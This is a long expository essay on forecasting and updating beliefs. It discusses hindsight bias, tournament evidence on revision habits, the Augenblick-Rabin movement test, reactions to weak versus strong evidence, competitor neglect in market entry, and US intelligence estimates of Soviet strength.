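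His paper is recent, and some scholars have challenged it. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, as quoted in SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), accepts that he has exposed many ethical breaches but notes that not everyone finds his case against the book conclusive. At the least, the interference makes Martin's group poor evidence that people grow more confident when they are proved wrong. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs did, but the most common failing in his data was changing one's view in the right direction by too little.

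### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is people's tendency, after learning an outcome, to believe they would have predicted it or to remember giving it a higher probability than they did. It can keep a forecaster from realizing that she missed, whereas one who makes excuses for a miss at least knows about it.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people judged that ending more probable than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. In a study with Ruth Beyth, he asked students to forecast the outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their forecasts. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities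 than they had.

Some of what people say in hindsight is sound. After the rival's success, the company head has good reason to believe it was fast all along, so she should now think that its chance of succeeding had been about 24%. She can correctly conclude that success was likelier than she thought. But she would be wrong to say that she had thought it fairly likely, because that would hide her forecasting miss.

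The same slip can shrink her revision. Suppose she misremembers the chance she gave a slow rival as 12% instead of 4%. The likelihood ratio falls from 8.5 to 2.8, and her credence that the rival is fast rises from 20% to 41% instead of 68%. She made no excuses and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but her revision is less than half the size it should be because she misremembered a number she never wrote down.

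*Expert Political Judgment* reports that Tetlock's foxes were more likely than his hedgehogs to remember their past mistakes. That may partly explain why they changed their minds more, since an expert who doesn't recall being wrong sees no mistake to correct.

### Frequent revisions and small steps

Tetlock's experts gave their confidence once before an outcome and once after it. How revising relates to accuracy is easier to study in people who revise many forecasts while the questions are still open. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses data on such people from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The study covered 515 volunteers and 481 questions, mostly about geopolitics. Half of the questions stayed open for 81 days or more. The volunteers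 worked alone and could revise whenever they liked.

The average volunteer made two forecasts per question, a first one and a single revision, and the average revision was 20 percentage points. To test whether the size and frequency of revisions predicted accuracy, the researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured these habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this fifty times. An untrained forecaster with average habits had an expected Brier score of 0.36. The expected score improved to 0.33 with revisions averaging 10 points and worsened to 0.39 with revisions averaging 31 points. Frequency made as much difference: the expected score was 0.33 for someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for someone who made 1.1. Forecasters who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse than those who rarely did so.

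The researchers also divided the volunteers into four groups, according to whether they were above or below the median on each habit.

| Size and frequency of revisions | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

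Discrimination measures the same quality as the refinement part of the Brier score, but a higher figure is better. The best group beats the worst by 0.140, and 0.119 of that comes from discrimination. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions were well calibrated, but most of their lead came from knowing more about which events would happen.

Forecasters who revised in small steps tended to have accurate first forecasts, but step size was much more weakly linked to the accuracy of their last forecasts. Small steps were mostly a sign that a forecaster had little left to correct. Suppose an event is going to happen, and by the end the news justifies 95%. A forecaster who began at 80% needs to move 15 points, while one who began at 50% needs to move 45. If the second forecaster moves only 15 points, he stops at 65%, and his Brier score is 0.245 instead of 0.005. Atanasov and colleagues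 warn against reading their results as advice to make small revisions. When they shrank everyone's revisions in a simulation, accuracy got worse.

Frequent revision looks more worth copying. Frequent revisers were no more accurate than others in their first forecasts, and their advantage was largest in their last ones, so they seem to have gained it along the way. They also logged in more often and clicked on more links to news stories. However, the volunteers chose how often to revise, and those who revised often also knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. Making a less curious person revise every week might improve their accuracy much less.

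The project named the top 2% of performers superforecasters at the end of each season. These 175 people averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, against 2.0 in the main sample, and their average step was 11 points instead of 20. The comparison exaggerates the effect of skill alone, because superforecasters had all received training and worked in teams of 12 to 15. Among them, smaller steps still went with better scores. The link between frequent forecasting and better scores was about a third weaker than in the main sample and no longer statistically significant, so someone who already revises five times per question may gain little from a sixth revision.

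The right size for a revision depends on the evidence, so the success of small steps is consistent with Tetlock's finding that experts move too little. The company head ought to move her credence in "fast rival" by 48 points after one surprising success, and a superforecaster's typical 11 points would leave her far short. Forecasters in the tournament rarely needed to make revisions that large. Of the questions that had a status quo, 77% ended with it intact, and most news reached the forecasters in small pieces. Small steps predicted accuracy on timed questions where nothing happened by the deadline. On the other questions, which include those where something did change, the link was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance, though only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included. Atanasov and colleagues expect their results to apply less well to fields such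 as clinical drug trials, where a few highly informative results settle most of the uncertainty. Forecasting a rival firm that works in secret and then launches a product is more like forecasting a drug trial than like answering most of the tournament's questions.

### Training and feedback

The project also tested whether training makes forecasters more accurate. It randomly assigned about half of the volunteers to a course of roughly one hour, and in each of the four seasons those volunteers were about 8 to 10% more accurate than the rest. Because the assignment was random, differences in diligence or intelligence can't easily explain the gain.

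The course taught people to start from base rates, combine conflicting sources, and revise when new information arrived. Pavel Atanasov gives examples in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*. Someone who sees one poll with her candidate ahead and another with the candidate behind should average the two instead of believing the one she prefers. Someone asked whether the leader in October will win the presidency should count how often the October leader won in the past ten elections before thinking about yard signs in her town. The company head would similarly find out how often firms of the rival's size have caught up within a year, and start from that figure.

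The trained volunteers' revisions were about 12% smaller than those of the untrained, although nobody had told them to make small revisions. They also revised about 15% more often, but that difference could be due to chance. A statistical analysis attributes 29% of the gain in accuracy to the smaller revisions. That figure is uncertain because only the training was randomly assigned, not the size of the revisions. If training improved the first forecasts, that would have led to both smaller revisions and better scores.

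Everyone in the tournament, including the untrained volunteers, could look up their own scores and accuracy rank throughout the season, so the 8 to 10% is what an hour of instruction added for people who already had feedback. We can't tell from the experiment how much the feedback itself helped, because every group had access to scores. A forecaster can see from her score that she missed and by how much, but not whether the fault was in her base rate, her reading of the news or the list of hypotheses she started with. The course at least gave her possible causes to check.

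## Checking whether a record of revisions is calibrated

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still revise badly, as the analyst who used only her latest report did. Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that detects mistakes like hers. It uses only the forecaster's successive probabilities, so you can run it without knowing what news she saw or how she should have interpreted it.

### The movement test

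Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p over time. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, at 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in uncertainty between two dates. For someone who revises by Bayes' rule, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. People who change their minds for good reasons are learning something, so they should end up surer. Someone who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% accumulates a lot of movement without becoming any surer.

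Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads.

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16 and always ends at zero, so its reduction is 3/16 too. The equality holds only on average, and none of the four paths has a movement of 3/16.

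The proof is short. If a forecaster revises from p to q, her movement is (q − p)² and her uncertainty reduction is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives:

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q)

She knows p when she states it, and q must average p by the rule on expected later beliefs, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same is true of the sum over all her revisions. If she eventually learns the outcome, her expected movement is p(1 − p), where p is her first forecast, however the news arrives in between.

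The right-hand side of the formula is positive when someone above 50% moves down or someone below 50% moves up, so excess movement means that forecasts return towards 50% more than they should. For a revision that starts at exactly 50%, the right-hand side is always zero. A forecaster who jumped from 50% to 75% on every question, whatever the news, would break Bayes' rule, but the test would not detect the error in those jumps.

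The test does detect the analyst who used only the latest report. She starts at 50%, moves to 80% or 20% after the first report, has a 32% chance of switching to the other number after the second, and then learns the outcome. Her movement averages 0.365. It should average exactly 0.25, as it would have if she had combined the reports.

### What the ratio can tell you

Augenblick and Rabin compare forecasters by dividing average movement by average uncertainty reduction. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than the forecaster's gain in certainty justifies. They simulated how several biases affect the ratio. Each simulated forecaster starts at 50%, receives twenty signals that are each right 75% of the time, and then learns the outcome. She can give the wrong weight to her existing forecast or to the new signal, and the weight works as an exponent on the odds. With a weight of 0.75 on her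 existing forecast, she treats odds of 4 to 1 as 2.8 to 1.

| Weight | Ratio if she misweights her existing forecast | Ratio if she misweights new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.44 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| 1.05 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.27 |

A ratio above 1 suggests that she overreacts to news or neglects base rates and other things she already knew. A ratio below 1 suggests that she underreacts or clings to her earlier view. The ratio alone doesn't show which explanation is right in either case. For example, a ratio of about 1.15 could come from overweighting each new signal by 15% or from underweighting everything she already knew by only 5%. Clinging to an earlier view barely lowers the ratio, and clinging harder doesn't always lower it further.

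A low ratio needn't come from stubbornness either. The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning, play by play, from how similar situations turned out over about ten years. Across 11,753 games its ratio was 0.93, although its forecasts are well calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, among other explanations, that the game may have changed. If teams that lead by two runs in the last inning used to win 90% of the time and now always win, an estimate based on the old games will be too low.

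### How much data the test needs

One series of forecasts rarely shows whether a forecaster is calibrated, and a single surprise is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the company head had revised her 10% forecast every month and had come down to about 2% when the rival succeeded. Her jump to 100% would make her total movement 0.96, more than ten times the 0.09 that her first forecast implied. If the rival had failed, she would have moved down to zero in small steps that totaled less than 0.001. A perfect Bayesian who started at 10% would show the same pattern, with a large movement about one time in ten and almost none otherwise. A jump from a low probability to certainty is always a large movement, even when there were good reasons for the low probability.

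A single series can count against a forecaster if it contains many swings. For a Bayesian who starts at 50%, movement averages 0.25. It can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, because anything more would raise the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff from 5 to about 2.07 with a longer proof, and believe from numerical work that the true figure is close to 1.31. Eight or nine swings between 30% and 70% would reach 1.31. For a forecaster who starts at 10%, the best cutoff they prove is 1.64, well above the company head's 0.96.

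Very small movement in a single series of forecasts doesn't prove that the forecaster is miscalibrated. For example, suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and he has a 50% chance of reaching election day without one. Each day without a gaffe raises his chance of winning slightly. If the campaign is long enough, the total movement in the half of cases where he wins will be close to zero, even though the forecaster has updated correctly.

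The test therefore usually pools many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when the total movement is at least 3, a rule of thumb they chose after extensive simulations. For questions with known outcomes, one can instead add up p(1 − p), where p is each question's first forecast, and require a sum of at least 3. That takes 12 questions that start at 50%, or 34 that start at 10%.

These are the minimum numbers for reliable statistics, and detecting a moderate bias takes more. In another simulation, where forecasters gave new evidence a weight of 1.2, the test detected the bias in 10% of samples of ten questions, 23% of samples of thirty and 62% of samples of a hundred. These figures assume the questions are unrelated, so 34 forecasts about the same rival would provide much less evidence than 34 unrelated ones.

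### Excess movement in the tournament

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters from the geopolitical tournament, who had made about 593,000 forecasts on 291 questions between 2011 and 2014. The ratio was 1.20, and 64% of the forecasters had moved too much. The tendency was partly a personal trait, since forecasters' excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.23 with their excess movement in the second half, and at 0.71 among those who had made an above-average number of forecasts.

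Careless reporting could produce a similar result, because random errors in the stated numbers add movement without adding knowledge. But for forecasts near 50%, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points to produce a ratio of 1.20, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. They also point out that if people's real beliefs fluctuate that much for no reason, the test should flag them. In their main example, rounding to the nearest 5% had almost no effect on the ratio, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.09.

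Forecasters in the same tournament seem to have made their revisions slightly too small, though larger ones would hardly have improved their scores. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts of 515 of them with every revision made up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions worsened the Brier scores of people's last forecasts by as much as 4%, while revisions 20 to 30% larger improved them by about 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have scored better with larger revisions, and 25% with smaller ones.

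The two analyses conflict because the simulation scored only each person's last forecast on a question. Making every revision 30% larger makes the distance between the first and last forecasts 30% larger, apart from forecasts that hit 0% or 100%. A detour from 40% to 60% and back adds nothing to that distance, but the movement test counts both legs. A forecaster can therefore move too much along the way and still finish too close to where she started. The different samples can't explain the conflict, because Atanasov and colleagues also ran a version of the movement test on their own forecasters and found excess movement.

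Overconfident first forecasts have a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster starts at 80% on questions where the event happens only half the time. She then receives a report that is right 90% of the time, so she should finish at 90% or 10%. Instead she moves to 85% after a favourable report and 20% after an unfavourable one. Both revisions are too small, yet her movement averages 0.28, which is 1.7 times the 0.16 implied by her first forecast. Making both revisions 15% larger would improve the Brier score of her last forecasts from 0.193 to 0.182.

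Atanasov and colleagues' results suggest that poor first forecasts matter in practice. People who revised in large steps tended to start from less accurate forecasts, and their excess movement averaged 0.074 per question. Among people who revised in small steps it averaged 0.006, which could be due to chance. A forecaster with a ratio of 1.2 would therefore do better to check whether her first forecasts are calibrated and how often she reverses a revision soon after making it than simply to shrink her revisions.

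### When predictable drift is a fault

People sometimes claim that a rational forecast should never drift in a predictable direction. They compare it to a share price. If everyone knew the price would rise, they would already have bought the shares. On this view, a company head whose forecast slides from 10% to 9% to 8% should have said 8% from the start.

The claim confuses the average of her later forecasts with the direction they will probably take. Only the average has to equal today's forecast. On a question with a deadline, like hers about the rival, her forecast will most likely drift down, with a small chance of jumping to 100%. If it is 10% today, she can be 90% sure that it will fall to zero. But if she lowered it to zero now, she would be ruling out something that has a one in ten chance of happening.

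The rule does limit how confident the company head can be that her probability will rise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. So she can't be more than 50% sure that her 10% will ever reach 20%.

Carlsmith also says that people should generally expect to move towards the truth as evidence comes in. A reader of his essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, objected that someone looking for a waterfall becomes less confident with every mile that passes without one, even if there is a waterfall at the very end. Carlsmith is right on average over all the places where the waterfall might be, but the reader is right that on a particular journey someone can revise properly and still move away from the truth almost the whole way.

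Forecasts can drift predictably without a deadline too. If the analyst with two reports is at 80% and combines them properly, her next revision will probably be upwards, because future evidence will probably support the outcome she already favours. A downward revision is less likely but would be larger.

The movement test doesn't determine how many revisions a forecaster should make, because many small steps or a few large ones can produce the same total. Thomas Kwa's comment *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers someone who gives a 50% chance to an AI catastrophe and always revises by one percentage point. Each step adds 0.0001 to a movement that must average 0.25, so this person needs about 2,500 steps to reach certainty, or four to five a week for ten years. A reply describes someone who also starts at 50% but thinks the catastrophe, if it happens, will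 come without warning and is equally likely at any time in those ten years. That person moves by about a tenth of a point in a typical week and makes at most one large jump. Kwa and the replier agreed that both patterns are possible, though they considered a complete lack of warning signs unrealistic for a well-informed person. A forecast that barely moves therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecaster is neglecting the news.

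A drift across many questions is stronger evidence, provided that the average includes forecasts that jumped to 100% because the event happened. Suppose the company head gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated successes by rivals within the year. By July she should expect about five to have happened and her forecasts for the other 95 to have fallen to about 5%. Those 95 alone would show a suspiciously steady decline, but the average over all hundred would still be about 10%. If fifteen had happened by July, the average would have risen to nearly 20%, which would be good evidence that her initial forecasts were too low.

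Testing whether the average revision is zero finds errors that the movement test misses. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who revised correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With a hundred questions, the average-revision test detected the error 52% of the time. The movement test detected it 6% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%. To use the average revision, she has to word every question in the same direction, such as "the rival will succeed", because upward and downward errors would otherwise cancel out. She can also check whether upward revisions tend to be followed by more upward revisions, again with the jumps included. That would suggest she is absorbing news too slowly.

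### Weak and strong evidence

People may overreact to some kinds of news and underreact to others, and a single ratio would not show both errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of sixteen strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. If a signal was right 60% of the time, the correct answer after seeing it was a 60% chance that the possibility it favored was true.

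Participants revised too much when the signal was right less than 60% of the time, and treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. They revised by roughly the right amount when the signal was right 60% to 67% of the time, and too little above that. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at about 64%. Most earlier experiments had found underreaction, but they had rarely tested weak signals. A survey of more than 500 such experimental treatments included none with a signal that was right less than 60% of the time.

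Augenblick and colleagues fit a curve to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

If strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve crosses from overreaction to underreaction at the reported 64%. A signal that justifies 51% then takes the average person to about 52%, and one that justifies 95% takes them only to 88%. If the same curve held for the company head, she would react far too little to the rival's success, which is rare, raising her credence in "fast rival" from 20% to about 55% instead of 68%. She would react slightly too much to a quiet year, which is the usual case, lowering her credence from 20% to 14.1% instead of 14.7%.

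Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people have only a vague sense of how strong a piece of evidence is, so they estimate its strength as closer to moderate than it is. Consistent with this, participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning and those with more practice at the task made smaller errors in both directions. When participants could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. An executive with the same habit would pay for many rumours about a rival when one thorough test of the rival's product would tell her more.

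The stakes in the experiment were small, so Augenblick and colleagues also applied the movement test to about five million sports bets and four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. They couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time left until the outcome as a proxy, because a day's news is weak evidence about share prices three months away but strong evidence about tomorrow's. Prices moved too much while the outcome was distant and tended to move too little near the end. In the options data, the change came about two weeks before the contracts expired. Option prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they measure belief imperfectly, but the sports bets showed the same broad pattern.

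This could help explain the tournament results. Forecasters who overreact to the many small items of news and underreact to the few important ones will move too much in total and still stop short of the right answer. It would also fit Tetlock's experts, who moved too little after outcomes that were strong evidence by their own figures. Neither study measured the strength of each piece of news, so this is a conjecture.

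Overreaction and underreaction can also offset each other, leaving a ratio close to 1 for the whole record. On the betting exchange Betfair, Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of 1.05 across some 286,000 sporting events, and 1.01 after they removed very small trades, even though prices overreacted early in the games and underreacted later. A forecaster with enough questions should therefore calculate the ratio separately for early and late revisions.

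## When people underestimate rivals and when they overestimate them

A forecaster who revises well can still start from a poor estimate of her rivals. Psychologists and economists have studied these estimates by asking people to decide whether to enter a competition, because the right decision depends on how strong the other entrants are. In the best-known experiment, people entered too often and lost money. Later researchers found that people also overestimate their rivals, and that the difficulty of the task strongly affects which mistake they make.

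### Entering a crowded market

The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published that experiment in 1999. In each round, groups of 12 to 16 people decided whether to enter a market with room for only two, four, six or eight of them. Everyone started with $10, and anyone who stayed out kept it. The experimenters ranked the entrants. Those ranked within the market's capacity shared a gain of $50, with more for higher ranks, and the rest lost their $10.

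In a market with room for four, the top entrant gained $20 and the fourth gained $5. If nine people entered, the four winners together gained $50 and the five losers together lost $50, so the group broke even. Each further entrant cost the group $10.

The experimenters assigned ranks at random in half of the rounds and by scores on puzzles or a trivia quiz about sports and current events in the other half. They also varied the invitation, so some groups had simply signed up for an experiment, while others had read that their pay would depend on their knowledge of trivia. The table gives the entrants' average total profit per round.

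| Invitation | Random ranks | Ranks based on skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $19.79 | $10.83 |
| Mentioned skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 |

In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, when ranks depended on skill, groups recruited for an ordinary experiment had about one extra entrant in the market, while groups who had volunteered for a contest of skill had almost three and lost money overall. A taste for gambling can't explain the difference, because the same people entered less often when ranks were random. Participants also forecast how many others would enter, and Camerer and Lovallo concluded from these forecasts that most of them expected many competitors but thought they would do better than those competitors.

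Camerer and Lovallo called the volunteers' mistake reference group neglect. Each volunteer knew he was good at trivia but forgot that the others had volunteered for the same reason. This mistake is a form of competitor neglect, in which people judge their chances by their own strengths and give too little weight to their rivals' strengths.

The result has not replicated well. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with equal numbers of men and women, because six of the eight original sessions had included only men. They tested 118 people in New Zealand under nearly the same rules, and 112 in the Czech Republic with addition problems instead of the quiz. In New Zealand, total profit was about $3 per round lower when ranks were based on skill, compared with $18 lower in the original experiment. The drop in the Czech Republic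 was similar to New Zealand's, relative to the prizes. Neither drop was statistically significant, but both were in the same direction as the original, so a much smaller effect may exist.

The invitation that mentioned skill didn't lead to more entry either. In New Zealand it led to less, because women who answered it entered in only 27% of their decisions, compared with 43% for women who had received the ordinary invitation. The women who answered the skill invitation also scored lower on the quiz than the men who answered it, so their caution was reasonable.

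Danková and Servátka also checked whether the volunteers were more skilled than other participants, which Camerer and Lovallo had not reported. In both countries, people who had volunteered for a contest of skill scored no better than people who hadn't known there would be one. The volunteers therefore didn't face stronger rivals, and they lost nothing by ignoring how the others had been recruited. The same may have been true in Camerer and Lovallo's 1999 study. The invitation might have attracted people who overrated themselves, and they would have lost money even if they had thought about their rivals as much as anyone else.

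A cleaner test changes only the players' opponents. Schüßler (2018), in *The Influence of Overconfidence and Competition Neglect on Entry into Competition*, had 189 people in Munich add two-digit numbers for three minutes. They could take €0.50 for each correct answer, or €1 for each if they beat an opponent and nothing if they lost. Half would face a random person from an earlier session. The others would face someone from that session who had also chosen to compete, and those people were better at the task on average. Anyone who thought about this should have been less willing to compete.

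The share of participants who chose to compete was about 5 percentage points lower against the stronger opponents, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and people lowered their stated probability of winning by only about 2 or 3 points. Schüßler reads this as competitor neglect. The entry figures alone only weakly support that reading, because the margin of error runs from a 17-point drop, which would be a substantial response to better opponents, to a 7-point rise. Participants also didn't enter too often overall, since a third chose to compete and about 36% would have earned more on average by competing.

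### Founders and eBay sellers

Evidence from real markets is messier, but it covers decisions that people made with their own money. The founders and non-founders whom Moore and colleagues studied said they had looked mainly at their own competence and less at their rivals'. Someone who finds a business hard to understand should ask whether everyone else does too, since a mediocre firm can do well against worse ones. However, these are people's own accounts, and someone explaining a past choice may talk about herself even if she did consider the competition.

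In *eBay's Crowded Evenings*, Simonsohn studied when sellers end their auctions. Many bids on eBay arrive just before an auction ends, so an auction that ends at 8 p.m. depends mostly on people online in the evening. If sellers took one another into account, the share of auctions ending in the evening would match the share of bids placed then. If a larger share of auctions ended in the evening, those sellers would get lower prices, and some would do better at another time.

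He examined nearly 15,000 DVD auctions from October 2002. Bidders placed 25% of their bids between 5 and 9 p.m., but 37.6% of the auctions ended in those hours. A seller who ended a single-DVD auction at 8 p.m. instead of noon was about 13 percentage points less likely to sell the DVD, and could expect about 38 cents less on a price of around $10. A seller of a boxed set was about 5 percentage points less likely to sell it in the evening, and could expect about $3.40 less on a price of around $56.

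Convenience might explain why so many auctions ended in the evening, because an auction ended by default at the time of day when the seller listed it, and many people are free in the evening. But sellers could pay ten cents to choose another time, and 48% of the auctions whose sellers did so ended in the evening, compared with 36% of the rest. Few sellers paid the fee, but large sellers also ended 45% of their auctions in the evening, and experienced sellers chose the evening more often than beginners did.

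Simonsohn also had an assistant check all 26 eBay guides in two bookshops. Fourteen based their timing advice only on when the most buyers were online. Two pointed out that more sellers would also be competing then.

Unlike the trivia players, these sellers could go wrong without overrating themselves, because one copy of a film is as good as another. Simonsohn explains their mistake with a model in which people reason to different depths. Some sellers pick a time at random. Others notice that this leaves many evening buyers unserved, and move their auctions to the evening without considering that other sellers have noticed the same thing. They may not learn from experience, because a seller who always ends her auctions at 8 p.m. never finds out what she would have earned at noon.

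A company head can underestimate the competition for an opportunity that everyone can see. If a new use for her technology is obviously profitable, her rivals have probably noticed it too. Her forecast of her share of that market should depend on how many of them she expects to enter, even if she thinks her product is as good as theirs.

### Easy and hard tasks

Competitor neglect can make rivals look stronger or weaker than they are. Most people think they are better than average at using a computer mouse and worse than average at sculpting. They seem to consider how well they do the task themselves and forget that others find it easy or hard too. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, found that people in competitions also overrated their standing on easy tasks and underrated it on hard ones, so too many competed when the task was easy and too few when it was hard.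 Collins, in *Overconfidence*, reports that the experiment Moore and colleagues ran alongside their study of founders found excess entry only when the industry looked easy to compete in.

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish overestimation (thinking one performed better than one did) from overplacement (thinking one ranks higher than one does). On a hard test, people tend to overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others. On an easy test, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. A general tendency to think well of oneself can't explain why the two errors run in opposite directions.

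Moore and Healy, in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, explain the pattern by the difference between what people know about themselves and what they know about others. Suppose that scores on a certain kind of quiz average 5 out of 10. After taking one, a woman has an impression of how well it went. Such impressions vary from one person and one quiz to the next, and the variance has three sources:

- half comes from the difficulty of the quiz, which affects everyone;
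- a quarter comes from the person's own ability;
- a quarter comes from her misjudging which of her answers were right.

Difficulty and her ability both affect her own score, so by Bayes' rule, she should move her estimate of that score three-quarters of the way from 5 towards her impression. Of the two, only difficulty affects other people's scores, so she should move her estimate of their scores only halfway.

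| Quiz | Everyone's actual score | Her estimate of her own score | Her estimate of others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 3 |

She thinks she is a point ahead on the easy quiz and a point behind on the hard one, although everyone got the same score. She would make these errors even if she had no stake in the result. More careful reasoning wouldn't remove them, because her estimates are already the best she can make without knowing whether the quiz was easy or she was good at it. The errors cancel out over many quizzes, but she will underestimate her rivals on almost every easy one.

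Information about other people should therefore help, and Moore and Small (2007) found that both errors shrank when participants learned how others had performed. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because telling people about others also makes them pay attention to others. Schüßler gave half of her participants their own score, the average score in an earlier session and the full distribution. Those who had been most wrong about themselves or others corrected their estimates the most. But the information did not lead participants to account for their opponents having chosen to compete, perhaps because an average score is a poor guide to rivals who are better than average.

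For the company head, the difficulty of a quiz corresponds to the difficulty of a technical problem. Suppose her engineers solve a problem in four months when such problems usually take a year. If two-thirds of the variance in these times comes from the problem and one-third from the firm, she should expect rivals to need about 6.7 months. But if better tools have made the problem easy for everyone, rivals will also need four months, and her lead will be nearly three months shorter than she thinks. If her engineers had taken 20 months, she would have expected rivals to need about 17, and might have given up on the problem even though it was just as hard for them.

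A study summarized in Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Overestimate Their Abilities While Others Underestimate* qualifies this account. Some people who think they are better than average are right, so the researchers looked separately at those who were wrong. Those who wrongly thought they were better had mainly overestimated their own performance, while those who wrongly thought they were worse had mainly misjudged other people's. A company head who believes she is ahead might therefore learn more from an outside test of her own product than from another report on her rival's. If she believes she is behind, the report may be more useful.

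### When apparent overconfidence is rational

Economists have raised a more basic objection to much of this research. Most people can have good reason to think they are better than average, if they correctly use the private information they have about themselves. Schüßler cites a 2011 paper by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra, who showed that many findings of overconfidence are consistent with Bayes' rule.

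Suppose half of a hundred founders are strong and half are weak, and none of them knows which she is. Each tries a small project first. All 50 strong founders succeed, and so do 30 of the weak ones. A founder who succeeded has a 50 in 80 chance of being strong, or 62.5%. If someone asks all the founders whether they are probably in the better half, 80 will say yes. Each of those 80 has drawn the correct conclusion from what she knows, though as a group they look overconfident because only 50 founders can be in the better half.

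If the 80 then start firms and the weak ones fail, 30 firms will fail. The failures don't show that the founders made a mistake either. A founder who makes $1 million if she is strong and loses $1 million if she is weak gains $250,000 on average. She may know that her chance of failure is more than one in three.

The simplest way for researchers to separate this account from real overconfidence is to ask for probabilities instead of a yes or no. In the example, 80 founders should say 62.5% and 20 should say 0%, which averages 50%. If the 80 said 75%, the average would be 60%, and private information could not explain that, because only half the founders can be in the better half. The same check works for rival firms in a race that only one can win. If ten firms each give themselves a 30% chance of finishing first, their probabilities add up to 300%, and most of them must be too optimistic.

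Schüßler asked participants for more detail than a single probability. They spread 100 tokens over ten ranges of possible scores, once for themselves and once for a random other person, and earned more if they put tokens on the right range. By the second round, their beliefs were fairly accurate on average, but weaker participants still overestimated themselves and underestimated others, while stronger participants did the opposite. These errors don't show vanity, because they can come from the same cautious use of limited information as in the quiz example.

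Asking people for estimates before the choice may have made them more careful. In extra sessions with 158 people, Schüßler asked for estimates only after the choice, and choices seemed to depend less on how well people had done. Information about scores lowered entry by about 20 percentage points in these sessions, though it had made no difference in the main ones. People did not respond clearly to stronger opponents in either set of sessions.

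Profits also help test whether entrants are making a mistake. People who use their private information correctly stay out of markets where they expect to lose money, so entrants should not lose money on average over many rounds. Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers did lose money, which is hard to explain without some mistake on their part. In the two replications, entrants as a group made a profit in most rounds, so their behaviour fits the rational account much better. The eBay sellers' behaviour is harder to defend, because they had no private information that would make the evening a better time to sell a common DVD, and they earned less then.

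### Estimates of Soviet strength

During the Cold War, the United States made both errors about the Soviet Union. It first underestimated how soon the Soviets would have an atomic bomb, then greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles they had. Each mistake had several causes, but in both cases officials lacked important facts and some of the people making the estimates stood to gain from a particular answer.

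In July 1948, the CIA judged that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable date was mid-1953. It repeated those dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August. An American aircraft had already picked up radioactive dust from the explosion, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September. The test came ten months before the CIA's earliest possible date and almost four years before its most probable one.

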